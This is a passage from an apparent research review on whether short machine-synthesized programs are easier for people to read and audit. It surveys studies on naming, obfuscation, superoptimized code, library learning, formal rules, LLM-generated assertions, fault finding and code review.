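The raters also missed errors. For example, a model that had not seen the program wrote an explanation with instructions to count the gates before and after each test point on the path to the bulb. This method gives wrong answers when a circuit branches, but the raters gave the explanation 8, 6 and 9 points out of 10.

The explanation the researchers chose for the second lesson, on which gates a test can clear, appears to contain a similar error. Suppose gate 1 sends power to gate 3 through cable C, gate 2 also sends power to gate 3, and gate 3 needs both to light the bulb. If supplying power at C makes the bulb light up, gates 2 and 3 must be working, so the fault is in gate 1. The experts' text gives this answer. The language model's text says that a successful test clears only gates that get all their power from C. This circuit has no such gates, so a reader who followed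 that text would still suspect all three. This may be partly why the explanations didn't help. The researchers had checked the model's text for technical errors before the trial and judged that it described the learned strategy correctly.

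## Is shorter code easier to understand?

Shorter programs may not be easier to understand. In the ILP trials, the program that students understood least was one of the shortest. Most synthesizers prefer short programs, and people who call the results legible often do so because they are short.

A programmer can shorten code in three ways. Suppose some code adds 20% tax to each of three prices and sums the results. Renaming "price" to "p" saves characters but leaves every step in place. Summing the prices first and adding the tax once leaves fewer steps for the computer to run and for a reader to trace. Writing a function called "with_tax" and using it three times removes repeated text, but the computer still does the same work, and a reader has to know what the function does.

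### Names and familiar patterns

Experienced programmers usually use names and familiar patterns to guess what code does, then look for details that confirm the guess. If a function named "average" adds up numbers in a loop and then divides, they hardly need to look closer. Without such cues, they have to work out what each statement does and piece together the code's purpose.

Code seems to be easier to understand when its names are whole words rather than short names. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) describes an experiment in which professional C# developers looked for a defect in code and worked faster when the identifiers were words than when they were single letters or abbreviations.

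Abbreviations can also mislead. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) gives the example of a list of numbers named "str". Programmers normally read this as "string", meaning a piece of text, but here it stood for "start".

Longer names carry the same risk. In an earlier experiment, Avidan and Feitelson showed people six functions from real software libraries, either with the original variable names or with the letters a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions, the letters made no significant difference to how long people took, and only people who saw the original names made mistakes. Feitelson concludes that these names were worse than meaningless, although the developers presumably hadn't meant to mislead anyone.

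Familiar patterns can mislead readers too. Most loops start and stop in conventional places, and Feitelson reports that people make far more mistakes when a loop departs slightly from the convention. This could be a problem with synthesized programs, because a search that rewards only correctness and shortness won't necessarily produce code that follows programmers' conventions.

### Predicting what short functions return

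Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, measured how well people understand code without their usual cues. They took ten JavaScript and ten Python functions, all under 15 lines long, and altered each in four ways without changing its outputs. One version had meaningless variable names, and another had misleading names from unrelated code. A third had altered control flow, so the code did its work in a more roundabout order. For example, a call to a function stored elsewhere under a random name could replace a simple comparison. The fourth combined meaningless names with altered control flow.

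Fifty computer science undergraduates each had 75 minutes for 12 questions, which asked what a function returns for a given input. They had pencil and paper but could not run the code. Their 600 answers gave these accuracies:

| Version | JavaScript | Python | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.3% | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Meaningless names | 21.3% | 52.5% | 38.7% |
| Misleading names | 26.2% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
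| Altered control flow | 25.8% | 42.6% | 34.1% |
| Meaningless names and altered control flow | 15.9% | 48.2% | 31.1% |

The last column shows little effect from names because it averages two opposite results. With meaningless names, accuracy halved in JavaScript and rose by 15 points in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged wrong guesses, so students traced the code more carefully without them. That would agree with Avidan and Feitelson's result.

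However, the rise in Python could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09, even if we treat all answers as independent). The fall in JavaScript is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.015). The JavaScript test is also the closest the study comes to testing minified code, JavaScript that a tool has shrunk for faster downloading, partly by shortening the names. Because the researchers chose the functions separately for each language and used different tools to alter them, the difference between the two results may have little to do with the languages.

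The overall fall from 40.5% to 31.1% could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). The effect on time was more consistent. Students took about 140 seconds on average with the original code and about a minute longer with the altered versions.

The low accuracy on the original code matters at least as much for auditing as these differences. Students got six out of ten answers wrong on functions of fewer than 15 lines, though 16 of the 50 students had no experience with JavaScript and 14 had none with Python. The study probably understates how much good names help, because the researchers renamed almost every function "myFunct", even in the original version, so that the names wouldn't give away the answers.

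One of the functions shows that short code can take a lot of work to follow. It computes a sequence that begins 0, 0, 1, in which each later number is the sum of the three before it. Students had to give the result for an input of 14, which is 927. Writing out the sequence from the start takes 12 additions. But the function computes each later number by calling itself three times, so following the code literally would mean tracing 3,313 calls. Only one of the 12 answers from students who saw the original or misleading names was correct.

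Accuracy generally fell as functions got longer, but it rose with length when the names were meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues think longer code gives readers more structure from which to work out its purpose. The functions differed little in length, so the evidence is weak, but the extra structure could plausibly make a longer program with uninformative names easier to read than a very short one.

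Professionals would probably do better than these students, and would work differently. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) analysed reports by security testers who had attacked deliberately obscured software. The testers ran the code under controlled conditions, adapted their tools to it and narrowed their search to small parts.

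### Why length is a poor guide

Feitelson picks out two examples of code that researchers have used in experiments, one too easy and one hard. The easy one takes 22 lines to create a vehicle and increase its speed up to a limit. The hard one takes 11 lines to count the 1s in some binary data. It splits each group of eight bits in half, looks up the count for each half in a table and adds the two. For 10110110, it looks up 1011 and 0110 and adds 3 and 2. The method is simple once explained, but the code relies on bit operations that many programmers rarely use.

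Some ways of making code compact are known to confuse people. Gopstein and colleagues identified 15 potentially misleading coding practices, and Feitelson lists several of them. In many languages, for example, a computer evaluating "A or B" checks A first and skips B if A is true. A programmer can therefore write "saved or save()" instead of a longer "if" statement. A reader who takes this for an ordinary "or" may not notice that the code saves the file only if it isn't already saved.

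A shorter notation can also be clearer. In *An Empirical Study on the Impact of String Interpolation on Program Readability* (2026), 314 people read code that combined text with values. One notation joins the pieces with plus signs, as in "Dear " + name + ", you owe " + amount. The other puts the values inside the text, as in "Dear {name}, you owe {amount}". Plus signs made the code slower to understand and less readable, especially in complex expressions. The second notation is shorter, but it also looks like the text the program will produce, which may matter more than its length.

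Software engineers have tried to find better measures of difficulty than length. A well-known one is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 measures and found none that correlated strongly with how well people understood code, or with how well they thought they understood it. The students' answers became less accurate as cyclomatic complexity rose in JavaScript, but in Python they were most accurate for functions of medium complexity. In research on formal specifications, complexity also did not predict people's errors.

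These studies measure understanding narrowly. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reviewed experiments on reading code and found that 83.3% measured whether people gave correct results and 55.6% asked for their opinions. The tasks often involved tracing code, so most of this evidence is about how easily people can work out particular outputs. Much less of it is about finding faults or judging whether a program does what it should.

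### Which formulas people can interpret

Many learned programs are mathematical formulas, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much their length matters. The study used an online survey about 1,000 randomly generated formulas. Some questions were about a formula's output at a given input or its graph, and others were about how it behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it stays within limits. For each question, people chose one of four answers and stated how confident they were. The survey collected 2,672 answers from 334 people.

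The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence to get a score out of 100, then fitted this model:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (symbols) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (times one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on another)

Non-arithmetic operations include sines, cosines, powers and square roots. The formula sin(cos x) has three symbols, including two non-arithmetic operations, one applied to the other. Its predicted score is 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2. A formula of 29 symbols gets about the same score if its 14 operations are all addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. By this estimate, a reader may find the three-symbol formula as hard as one nearly ten times as long.

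Length still matters because formulas can differ by many symbols. Ten more additions and ten more numbers would lower the score by 9 points, twice the penalty for one nested function. The model explains only about half of the variation between groups of similar formulas, so it is a poor guide to any single formula. Still, designers who want people to read the result have a reason to penalise nested functions more heavily than extra terms.

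### A sign function in four instructions

The superoptimizer, a program from 1987, produced some of the clearest examples of code that is short in every respect but still hard to read. As Massalin explains in *Superoptimizer*, it searches for the shortest sequence of machine instructions that does the same thing as a given program by trying every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on.

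One of the superoptimizer's targets was the sign function, which returns 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. People normally write it with two tests, one for whether the number is above zero and one for whether it is below. A compiler produced nine instructions for this function, and clever programmers could write it in six. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no tests.

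The code uses two storage places, A and B, and the carry flag, a single bit that records whether an addition or subtraction has overflowed. A starts with the input x, and B can start with anything. The table follows three inputs through the program:

| Instruction | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A to itself | A = 10, carry 0 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = −10, carry 1 |
| Set B to B − B − carry | B = 0, carry 0 | B = 0, carry 0 | B = −1, carry 1 |
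| Set A to 0 − A − carry | A = −10, carry 1 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = 9, carry 1 |
| Set B to B + B + carry | B = 1 | B = 0 | B = −1 |

The first instruction doubles x, which moves its first bit into the carry flag. This bit is 1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The second instruction sets B to −1 if the flag is 1 and to 0 if the flag is 0, whatever B was before. The third is there to set the carry flag, which it does unless x was zero. Nothing uses the number it stores in A, although the instruction looks like a calculation. The last instruction then gives 0 + 0 + 1 for a positive number, 0 + 0 + 0 for zero, and −1 − 1 + 1 for a negative one.

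Tracing a single output through the short version takes four steps, fewer than in most programs. But Massalin calls the logic "really convoluted", and a reader who didn't already know what the program was for would have trouble working it out. The version with two tests has more instructions, but each of its lines describes one part of the behaviour, whereas every instruction in the short version contributes to all three cases.

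Even so, someone who knows the purpose can check such a program. The superoptimizer first ran each candidate on a few numbers, beginning with −1000, 0 and 456, and then on every number from −1024 to 1024. Massalin then inspected the programs that passed, found this easy because they had only about 4 to 13 instructions, and had not yet found a wrong one. This favours short programs, but it is a best case for an auditor, because Massalin was an expert and had the original program as an exact specification for the short one.

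Massalin also learned to recognise patterns in the output. The first two instructions of the sign function recur in the absolute value program, where they again extract the sign. A reader who has learned that pair can read it as one step, as programmers do with a familiar loop.

### How people turned a found program into Lion

Program searches don't always produce the shortest version of the programs they find. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used evolutionary search to find an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. They searched for programs partly because they consider them easier to analyse and understand than neural networks.

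The search started from a standard optimizer and made random changes, such as inserting, deleting or modifying a statement. It kept statements that had no effect on the result, since these could later become part of a useful change. By the end of a typical run, about 70% of the statements were useless. The researchers' software removed them, making programs about three times shorter.

After this cleaning, the chosen program still had 12 statements. Chen and colleagues simplified it into an optimizer called Lion, which has six. Both versions use the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the error, and a running average of past gradients:

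| Purpose | Program after automatic cleaning | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the gradient | limit its size, then take the arcsine | nothing |
| Choose a direction | 0.101 × gradient + 0.899 × average, divided by its own absolute value | the sign of 0.1 × gradient + 0.9 × average |
| Update the average | −0.109 × gradient + 1.109 × the undivided sum from the row above | 0.01 × gradient + 0.99 × average |
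| Pull weights towards zero | add 0.4602 × weight | add a chosen fraction of the weight |
| Set the step size | multiply by 0.0002 × learning rate | multiply by the learning rate |
| No purpose | store the hyperbolic cosine of the result | nothing |

Some of the simplifications are easy to follow. A number divided by its absolute value is 1 or −1, which is its sign. The hyperbolic cosine has no effect because the program overwrites the result at the next step before using it. The automatic cleaning probably missed this because the result is formally one of the program's outputs.

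The third row is harder to understand because its factor of 1.109 makes the average seem to grow at every step. The factor multiplies a mixture of the gradient and the old average, so the result is 0.003 × gradient + 0.997 × average, an ordinary running average that changes slowly. Any specialist would recognise this formula if it were written directly in the code, but the found program splits it across two odd constants.

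Lion is easier to reason about than the program it came from. It uses only the sign, so every weight changes by the same amount apart from the pull towards zero, which is why, according to Chen and colleagues, Lion needs a smaller learning rate than other optimizers. But people did the last part of the simplification, and in doing so they changed the program's behaviour slightly, for instance by removing a step that limited the gradient. This does no harm if people then test and use the simplified version, as they did with Lion.

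### Moving repeated patterns into functions

Library learning shortens a set of programs by finding patterns that recur in them and turning these into functions. DreamCoder, the system whose sorting program called an unnamed helper, alternates between searching for programs that solve its tasks and adding patterns shared by the solutions to its library. The next search can use the new functions as single steps, so it can find programs that were previously too long to reach.

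The usual aim is to minimise description length, the number of bits needed to write down both the library and the programs that use it. An operation that a program uses half the time takes 1 bit to write, and one that it uses a sixteenth of the time takes 4, because 2⁴ = 16. Simpler versions count symbols instead of bits. A function is worth adding to the library if it shortens the programs by more than the length of its own definition.

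Stitch, a faster tool for the second phase, looks for the function that saves the most. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, illustrate it with three small programs. In ordinary notation, and leaving out the instruction that applies the second one to every number in a list, they are:

| Original | Rewritten with f(a, b) = 3 + a × b |
|---|---|
| 3 + (2 + 4) × 2 | f(2 + 4, 2) |
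| 3 + 4 × (3 + x) | f(4, 3 + x) |
| 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)) | 2 × f(x, 2 + 1) |

If we count numbers, variables, operations and uses of f, the originals have 7, 7 and 9 symbols and the new versions have 5, 5 and 7. That saves six symbols, but the body of f adds five, so the total falls only from 23 to 22. If the pattern occurred in 20 programs, the same function would save 35 symbols overall.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether f means anything. A person who reads f(4, 3 + x) has to look up f, and may then wonder why someone would multiply two numbers and add 3. In a real library, functions can call other learned functions, so a reader may have to look up several definitions to understand one line. Grand, Wong and colleagues write in *LILO* (2023) that DreamCoder's libraries are "not necessarily interpretable" and take expert knowledge to decipher.

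LILO therefore adds names and documentation. In a set of word-editing tasks, Stitch found that many programs contained the pattern "a or e or i or o or u" and made it a function called "fn_42". LILO prompts a language model with the definition and some examples of its use to generate a name and a short description. The model produced the name "vowel_regex", where "regex" is short for regular expression. Consonants then became "not vowel_regex", which readers can understand without looking anything up.

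The researchers had a practical reason to do this. They used a language model to write the programs, and it often did worse when it had a library of unnamed functions. These were the average shares of test tasks solved over three runs:

| Task | No library | Unnamed functions | Named and documented functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing words | 76.1% | 53.2% | 62.9% |
| Reasoning about scenes | 88.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
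| Drawing shapes | 32.1% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Grand and colleagues suspect that the unnamed functions worked like deliberate obfuscation. Naming the functions recovered part of the lost performance on two of the tasks. LILO did best overall only when it also used conventional program search. Results varied a lot between runs, and the reader was a language model from several years ago, so the experiment is at most weak evidence about how people read code. But it shows that compression can make code harder to use for a reader that relies on names.

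The generated documentation also had errors. In the drawing library, the language model described two functions as repeatedly moving and turning but didn't mention that they draw polygons. It also described one of them as doubling a length that in fact stays constant.

### Do shared functions help people check code?

Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TroVE*, tested this on people. A language model wrote Python programs to answer questions about tables from Wikipedia, and six people judged whether the solutions to 100 questions were correct. The solutions came in three forms. Some used only basic operations, some defined a new function for each question, and some used functions from a small shared library, which TroVE builds up as it works and regularly clears of functions it seldom uses. The results were:

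| Form of the solutions | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic operations only | 77% | 25.5 seconds |
| A new function for each question | 88% | 30.7 seconds |
| Shared library | 87% | 17.5 seconds |

This task is more like an audit than predicting outputs is, because people had to decide whether a machine-written program was right. They worked fastest with the shared library, probably because they had to learn each function only once. A function made for a single question removed no repetition and added a definition to read, although people's judgements were about as accurate.

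In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, only about one in five of the model's answers to these questions was correct, so if the sample was typical, someone who rejected every solution would have scored about 80%, slightly more than people achieved with the basic operations. The functions also had descriptive names, such as "calc_rate_of_change", so the experiment can't separate the benefit of moving code into functions from the benefit of the names. With only six people, the differences between the forms are uncertain.

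### The functions people choose

Even with good names, a library may contain functions that people wouldn't think of making. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) had sixty people rebuild a series of black-and-white patterns on a grid by combining simple shapes. They could save any intermediate pattern as a helper to reuse later. The study compared their choices with those of compression methods.

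In the first experiment, each pattern extended an earlier one. A model that chose helpers the way DreamCoder does, by how much they shortened the solutions so far, did about as well as people. In the second, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part, and people's helpers shortened the whole series of solutions more than that model's or a language model's did. The researchers conclude that people look for patterns that will be useful in future tasks, while the usual methods compress only the solutions so far.

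People benefited from their helpers, needing about four steps per pattern in the first experiment, while the shortest known solutions without helpers averaged nearly nine. But the comparison with the models used the helpers that participants created most often, so it describes the group's choices and not any one person's library. Participants also made helpers for their own use and did not have to understand anyone else's. The study therefore gives a reason to expect compression to produce some unnatural functions, but it doesn't show how much harder those functions are to read.

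Description length can also be measured by how predictable code is to a language model, which may come closer to what people want than counting symbols. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) had one language model rewrite groups of programs around a shared library, and measured how predictable the code was to another. They chose this measure because minimising size alone can produce unnatural code, as in Perl Golf, a game in which programmers compete to write the shortest program and produce famously incomprehensible results. Under their measure, a long line that programmers write often can have a shorter description length than a short but unusual one.

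To see whether people agreed, the researchers had four people choose the better of two rewritten versions of the code for each of 19 sets of programs. Their choices agreed best with predictability, although length was also a reasonable guide. All four judges had helped write the paper, though they did not know the scores. They were told to care most about whether the functions would be reusable, and readability was one of several other criteria. The result is therefore slight evidence that familiar code is better than merely short code. The judges also did not have to predict an output or find a fault.

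## Can people find the faults in what they can read?

An auditor has to consider that the code might be wrong. In most experiments on reading code, people read correct code and say what it does, so they don't have to consider this. A few researchers have instead asked people to judge logical rules, check assertions about Python functions or look for faults in programs.

### Rules for capture the flag

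Some systems learn a formal specification from data, and their designers often call the result interpretable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at which times. None of the papers included a test of whether anyone other than its own authors could interpret the specifications.

One of the simpler learned rules that Siu and colleagues quote has two main symbols, G for "at every moment of this period" and F for "at some moment of this period". In plain words, the rule is:

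- If z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then v must be at least 3.31 at every moment from 473 to 490.
- If z doesn't stay below 1.69 for that whole period, then y must be below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491.

Anyone who knows the symbols can make this translation, but the rule is easy to misread. The second part applies as soon as z reaches 1.69, even briefly, but a reader might think z has to stay above 1.69. Even someone who reads the rule correctly can't tell from that alone whether a system that follows it will behave well.

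To test that kind of judgement, Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The participants judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never move. For each starting position, participants saw a rule that restricts the blue team's plans, and chose one of three answers:

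- The rule is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- The rule is invalid, because some plans that satisfy it lose.

After practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 rules and earned extra money for correct answers. They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than the 33% expected from random guessing, but slightly worse than the roughly 50% they would have scored by answering "valid" every time, since half of the rules were valid.

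Participants approved valid rules much more often than they rejected them, and they did the same with rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this tendency an affirmation bias. It raises accuracy on valid rules and lowers it on faulty ones, so a single accuracy figure can hide how few faults people notice.

They suggest that some participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Suppose a rule requires a blue agent to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps, and at home at some point in the same 20 steps. An agent that starts at home has already met the second requirement, so it can satisfy the rule without winning by walking to the flag and staying there. Someone who stopped after imagining an agent that fetches the flag and returns could easily miss this plan.

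Unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the low scores. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, though participants tended to prefer the text. Accuracy fell slightly as the rules became more complex, but this effect wasn't significant either. The rules had only 17 to 49 symbols, however, so rules that are much longer might well be harder.

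Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The difference was detectable but less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for an auditor to use in deciding which judgements to check again. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28), but the 13 who knew the most were very confident whether or not they were right.

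Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which logic students and researchers decided whether a given sequence of events satisfied a rule. They did better than the capture-the-flag participants, perhaps partly because they knew the logic and had only two answers to choose from. Their task was also closer to working out a single output, whereas the capture-the-flag participants had to consider every plan that a rule allowed. Even so, the students and researchers had more trouble recognising sequences that broke the rule than those that satisfied it.

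### Assertions about Python functions

Programmers might do better with a language they use every day. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested 86 people who knew Python, about two thirds of them professional developers, in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026). An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Some researchers have proposed having language models write assertions about a program's results, so that people can review a short statement of what the program should do instead of all its code.

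The researchers chose 26 short functions and gave each one a correct and an incorrect assertion, both written by language models. Participants saw ten functions, each with a description and one of its assertions. They assumed the function was correct and decided whether the assertion described it correctly.

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones, while tossing a coin would give 50% for both. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. Kaufman and colleagues had set out to study something else and did not expect such a large gap between the two recognition rates. But one that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001), and it agrees with the result for capture the flag.

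One of the functions, `has_close_elements`, takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. An incorrect assertion for it requires that either the function returned False, or the list contains two numbers i and j that are not equal and differ by less than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it gives these results:

| List | Correct answer | If the function returns the correct answer | If it returns the wrong answer |
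|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | False | no error | error |
| 1, 1.2, 5 | True | no error | no error |
| 1, 5, 1 | True | error | no error |

The assertion works correctly only in the first row. In the second row, it misses a wrong answer because it never raises an error when the function returns False, so a function that always returned False would pass. In the third row, the correct answer is True because the two 1s are zero apart. But the assertion skips pairs of equal numbers and compares only 1 and 5, so it raises an error when the function returns True and not when it returns False.

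The condition that i and j are not equal is probably meant to avoid comparing a number with itself. That would work if i and j were positions in the list, as they often are in programs. Here they are the numbers themselves, so the condition also excludes two equal numbers in different places. A reader who relies on the convention will see nothing wrong, as with Feitelson's list named "str".

Only 17.6% of the people who saw the incorrect assertion for this function recognised that it was wrong. Kaufman and colleagues report results for the correct and incorrect assertions of several functions, and four of them show how much people's approval can depend on something other than correctness:

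| What the function does | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the elements that two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| Checks whether any two numbers are close | 77% | 82% |
| Checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that all the brackets match | 18% | 18% |
| Checks whether three numbers are integers and one is the sum of the others | 82% | 25% |

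For the first three functions, people accepted the two versions about equally often. The researchers selected these functions because they were extreme cases, and on average only about 14 people judged each assertion, so the exact percentages mean little. But people rejected most assertions about the brackets in the third row, including the correct one, which shows that they don't simply approve everything.

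In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud while they judged assertions. They often compared an assertion with the function's description one condition at a time. This worked well for the function in the last row, because the incorrect assertion left out the requirement that the numbers be integers. But it doesn't expose a condition that is present but has the wrong effect, such as the one that excludes equal numbers.

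In 18 of the 29 cases where the developers concluded that an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example on which it failed. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. Developers may therefore skip this test when an assertion looks right. In the main experiment, people who noticed that an assertion was wrong took 123 seconds on average, and people who wrongly accepted one took 97.

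Most of the assertions came with an English comment. Comments gave no overall benefit, and even accurate ones did not significantly improve people's judgements. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, people judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment, but their confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the drop in accuracy was significant only in comparison with accurate comments (p = 0.037) and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. It still matters for synthesized programs that rely on generated documentation, which can have the same kind of gap, as LILO's descriptions of its drawing functions did.

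### How much an approval tells us

Of the 98 generated programs in Nguyen and Trinh's study that fitted every example, 22 were wrong. If someone judged all 98 as accurately as Kaufman and colleagues' participants judged assertions, they would approve about 56 of the 76 correct programs and 11 of the 22 wrong ones. Wrong programs would make up 17% of those approved, compared with 22% of the original 98, and the reader would have rejected about 20 correct programs. This estimate is rough, because people may be better or worse at judging whole programs than assertions, but it shows that approval from a reader with these error rates is weak evidence that a program is correct.

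Using several readers should help, though less than one might expect. If five people each had an independent 49% chance of noticing a fault, at least one would notice it 97% of the time. For a fault that only 17.6% of people notice, this falls to 62%. Most correct programs would also draw an objection from at least one of the five. These false objections are less of a problem if readers must support each objection with an input on which the program fails, because others can then check it.

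### Finding planted faults in familiar and unfamiliar code

Pointing to a fault may be easier than judging a whole program, especially for someone who knows the code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to write one short Java method themselves and produce another with a language model's help. For a third method, the participants read only a description of the task. The tasks were to remove a line break from the end of a text, convert percentages into grades and calculate invoices. The researchers varied which task each participant did in which way.

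The researchers then planted faults in the code, for example by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition. The participants' own methods and the generated ones received four faults each, and the method they had never seen received five. Participants knew that the code contained faults, had the task description and had to mark the faults without running the code. These were the average results:

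| Code | Faults found | Time spent | Wrong markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 3 of 127 |
| Generated with a language model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 4 of 116 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 17 of 134 |

Oertel and colleagues summarise the first two rows as people finding 11% more faults in their own code and being 20% faster. The 11% is a relative difference, equal to 8.5 percentage points. They tested the time per fault for statistical significance, but not the share of faults found. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, they estimate that people needed 33 seconds per fault in their own code, 42 in generated code and 87 in unseen code. The difference between own and generated code is only just significant (p = 0.043), while that between generated and unseen code is much clearer (p < 0.001).

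Part of the advantage came from memory. People said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own method and 34% of those they found in the generated one. Remembering the original code helps people notice a change to it, but not a fault that was there from the beginning. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well people would find their own mistakes, or mistakes that a language model made while they were working with it.

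An auditor of a synthesized program will usually never have seen the code before. Participants in that position missed a third of the faults in a single short method, although they knew what the method should do and that something was wrong with it. Someone who has chosen the examples and watched the search may be closer to the middle row, but they might have to spend a lot of time with the code first. Oertel and colleagues' participants spent about 15 minutes on average producing the method with the language model.

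### How many faults code reviewers find

Much more evidence comes from code review, in which developers read each other's changes before accepting them. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 29 developers and planted problems in programs of 75 to 528 lines. For instance, a number-conversion program used base 8 instead of base 16.

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues had 150 developers review a code change with two security flaws. The code revealed private data in an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break fairly quickly. The researchers told some of the developers to look for security problems and also gave some of these a checklist. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes a similar experiment with one planted flaw per review. *The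 Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) uses an organisation's records to estimate what share of defects developers found in quick reviews of their own code and what share colleagues found in slower inspections.

| Source | What people reviewed | Share of faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | Small programs with one to seven planted problems | 50% (median) |
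| Braz and colleagues | A change with two security flaws, no special instructions | 3% and 21% |
| Braz and colleagues | The same change, with instructions to look for security problems | 46% and 62% |
| *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* | A change with one security flaw | 59% |
| *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* | Their own code, at over 700 lines per hour | 14% |
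| *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* | A colleague's code, at a little over 200 lines per hour | 68% |

The faults and conditions differ too much for an average to be meaningful, but reviewers missed at least three faults in ten in every row, and often far more. These studies show that people often overlook faults in code they can read. None of them included a neural network, so they don't show that networks are easier to check than programs.

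About three quarters of the problems that Tufano and colleagues planted in the Java programs, and two thirds of those in the Python programs, were things like duplicated code or inaccurate documentation, which would matter less to an auditor than wrong outputs. However, the type of problem made no significant difference to whether people found it.

Some of their reviewers started from a review by ChatGPT, which mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average. These reviewers also found a median of 50%, no more than those without help. They concentrated on the parts of the code that ChatGPT had commented on and found few of the problems it had missed. The model was a version of GPT-4, and current models would find more. But any automated review could still draw attention away from the faults it misses.

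In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, only one of the 33 developers without special instructions noticed the private data in the error message, and that person worked at a bank that sends staff warnings about that kind of leak. Another developer in the group said they had focused on the code's structure and readability instead of its security. Nearly half of the developers who were given a one-sentence instruction to look for security problems found the leak. Checklists brought no significant further improvement, even when they listed only points relevant to the change.

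This is a problem for audits meant to reveal faults that nobody has pointed out. Reviewers seem to find mainly the kinds of fault they have in mind, and the designers of a learned program may not know what kinds to expect. Reviewers can also miss a fault after a direct warning. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 46% of the reviewers who had missed a flaw in how the code checked its input found it after being told that the change contained a vulnerability.

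### Review when there is twice as much code

People in experiments review a few programs, but synthesis can produce code much faster than anyone can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told developers to double their output with AI.

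The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. By then, it had marked about 90% of changes as written by AI. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Among the changes that people reviewed, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84% of changes. Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more comments and were no less likely to have a human reviewer. The growing volume of changes is a more likely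 explanation for the decline in human review.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues point out that the measure misses many defects. Developers don't reverse a change because of a fault nobody has noticed, so the reversal rate may look good because people are checking less.

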